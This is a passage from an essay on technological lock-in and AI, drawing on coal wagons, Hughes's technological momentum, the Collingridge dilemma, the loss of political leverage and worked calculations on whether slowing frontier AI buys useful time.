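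Britain's coal wagons are a harder case for Dafoe. They were small and old-fashioned, and many belonged to the collieries rather than to the railways that pulled them. The rules obliged the railways to carry them or compensate their owners, and larger wagons would have saved little until most of the small ones had gone. The historian Peter Scott, cited by Puffert, estimated that modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. Scott also found that few customers benefited from the small deliveries that another historian had cited in the wagons' defence. The wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways after the Second World War.

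The coal wagons are a closer parallel to AI than the keyboard is, because ownership and regulation kept them in use. They also show that an expensive arrangement can last for decades and still be reversible if someone has authority over all its parts.

### Momentum and the problem of knowing too late

Thomas Hughes, the historian of electrical systems, used "technological momentum" to describe how a large system becomes harder to redirect as it grows. He thought society mostly shapes a system while it is young, and the system does more to shape society once it matures. One of his cases was the German chemical firm BASF, which learned to run reactions at very high pressure to make ammonia. To keep its engineers and equipment busy after the First World War, it turned to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. Cheap oil made that petrol uncompetitive, and in 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had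 merged into, accepted a guaranteed price for it from the Nazi government. The firm's own skills and investments pushed it in this direction, without any need for imitation.

Dafoe recommends asking, before a large investment, whether it will make other options harder to choose later. That is sensible, but the answer depends on effects that may not be visible yet. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't know what its effects will be, and by the time they do, it has spread so widely that changing it is slow and expensive.

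The regulator who worried about insurance trainees had this problem, with only a suspicion in the second year and no proof until the fifteenth. Suppose a training rule costs insurers $10 million a year for the 13 years in between, or $130 million. Without the rule, there is a one in five chance that the country will later have to rebuild the skills, which would cost $1 billion. The expected cost of having no rule is $200 million, so the rule is worth having, even though there is a four in five chance that it will prove unnecessary. A regulator would struggle to defend such a rule, especially because the one in five figure is a guess.

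Collingridge advised people to prefer choices that are easy to correct, and to keep looking for signs that they were wrong. For example, an insurer could let its AI system decide a quarter of its claims on its own while clerks decide the rest. This is less efficient than full automation if the system works well, but a mistake would do much less damage.

### What AI adds to sunk costs

AI creates ordinary lock-in too. The connections between systems last longer than the chips, which become outdated within several years and so cause little lock-in. An insurer's claims system has to work with hospitals' billing software, the insurer's own records and the regulator's forms. If the insurer replaces one system at a time, each replacement has to fit the others, just as a railway's new carriage has to fit its existing track.

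AI might make some of this easier to undo. A system that writes software well could rewrite the connections in a week, when programmers would have needed a year. But it couldn't supply a clerk who has fifteen years' experience with difficult claims, or bring back a training programme that closed when its last teacher retired.

Drago gives another reason why the early years matter. He wants developers to build AI that assists people instead of replacing them, and he argues that they have more incentive to do so while ordinary people are still powerful consumers. People who fear for their jobs will pay for tools that keep them competitive, and having many customers lets developers improve those tools quickly. If automation passes some threshold first, AI that assists people could become too expensive compared with the alternatives, as he thinks happened to nuclear power, which was once feasible.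 Drago co-founded a company that builds this kind of AI, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

Suppose a million office workers each spend $200 a year on an AI assistant. Its developer takes in $200 million a year and spends $100 million of that keeping the assistant competitive. If half the workers lose their jobs and the others can afford only half as much, the developer takes in $50 million, too little to cover that cost, and gives up. The market for the assistant disappears even though half a million people could still use it.

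This reasoning is weaker where employers buy the tools. An insurer will pay for an AI assistant as long as a clerk who uses one does better work than AI alone, however little the clerk earns. Drago's argument also depends on assisting AI becoming good enough to compete, which he admits he can't guarantee. Dafoe points out that steering technology in this way is difficult because someone has to identify two workable paths and predict the consequences of both. Still, if assisting AI could compete at all, Drago is probably right that it would be easier to establish while its users have wages to spend.

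### When the people who object lose the means to act

Sunk investment increases the resources needed to reverse a choice. When people lose bargaining power, they have fewer resources to reverse it with, whether money, votes or strikes. Suppose a reversal would take 100 units of resources today and the people who want it have 400. If the amount needed rises by 10 percent a year and their resources stay the same, they have about 15 years to act. If their resources also fall by 10 percent a year, they have about seven.

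The two processes add up in that calculation, but they seem to differ in kind because of what happens afterwards. Old equipment wears out, and a cheaper alternative can make a switch worthwhile again. If a much better keyboard appeared, nearly everyone would gain from changing together, so they would need to coordinate. People who have lost their leverage would need the agreement of owners and officials who benefit from the existing arrangement, even if the alternative were free.

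Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to self-reinforcing processes, partly because people with authority can use it to increase their advantage over others. From 1890, southern US states used literacy tests, poll taxes and other rules to take the vote from most Black citizens. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The people with the most reason to repeal the rules could no longer vote against them, and Congress did not pass an effective remedy until 1965.

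The remedy did eventually come, because Black southerners kept some leverage and had allies elsewhere. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black residents made up most of the bus passengers, and from December 1955 they boycotted the buses for more than a year. Federal courts and northern voters also put pressure on the southern states, which did not control them. If AI replaced most people's work everywhere, those affected would have no fares or labour to withhold, and their potential allies might be just as weak. Outside pressure might still be possible if some countries kept their people in work.

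### What delay would buy

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment. This call for slower progress followed that summer's pauses and came from people who expect the capabilities to arrive anyway.

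In that case, a delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to act. The people in the earlier example had about seven years. If their government has a 10 percent chance each year of passing a law that protects them for good, the chance that it does so in time is about 52 percent. If a slowdown stops both the rising costs and the loss of leverage for two years, they have nine years, and the chance rises to about 61 percent. If the slower progress also costs the country $1 billion a year in lost benefits, the delay is worthwhile when the law is worth more than about $22 billion.

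The result depends heavily on the 10 percent. If governments act only after they have seen serious harm, and slower progress postpones that harm, the two extra years may pass without any law, and the country will have lost $2 billion for nothing. The dollar figure also understates some of the losses. A patient who dies in those two years gets no benefit from a treatment that AI helps to discover in the third year.

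Some of the objections in 2026 were about who should slow down, and whether anyone should. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and, according to ETV Bharat, pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. A company can deal with a fault this way if its own tests reveal it. But testing a model will not reveal that insurers have stopped training clerks, so someone outside the company needs to look for that kind of problem. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A country that slows down alone does risk losing ground to its rivals, and leading companies that agree on a pace might also use the agreement to keep out competitors. Both risks are reasons to want an agreement that governments can check, but also to expect that reaching one will take a long time.

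The start-up Mechanize, which Drago quotes, says that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. Even if that were true, waiting would have some value if society used the time to choose the terms of automation. A society in which most people still earn wages and pay taxes can impose terms that it might be unable to impose ten years later.

The effect of a delay depends mostly on what is delayed. Slower progress in capabilities can give people more time while they still have leverage. Legislators use up that time if they put off a decision while companies keep replacing staff, even though they may describe both delays as caution. Halting deployment completely also has a drawback, because people learn about many of a technology's effects only by using it. An insurer that automates a quarter of its claims for three years, and keeps its trainees,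 will learn far more about what its clerks are still needed for than one that waits three years and then automates everything.
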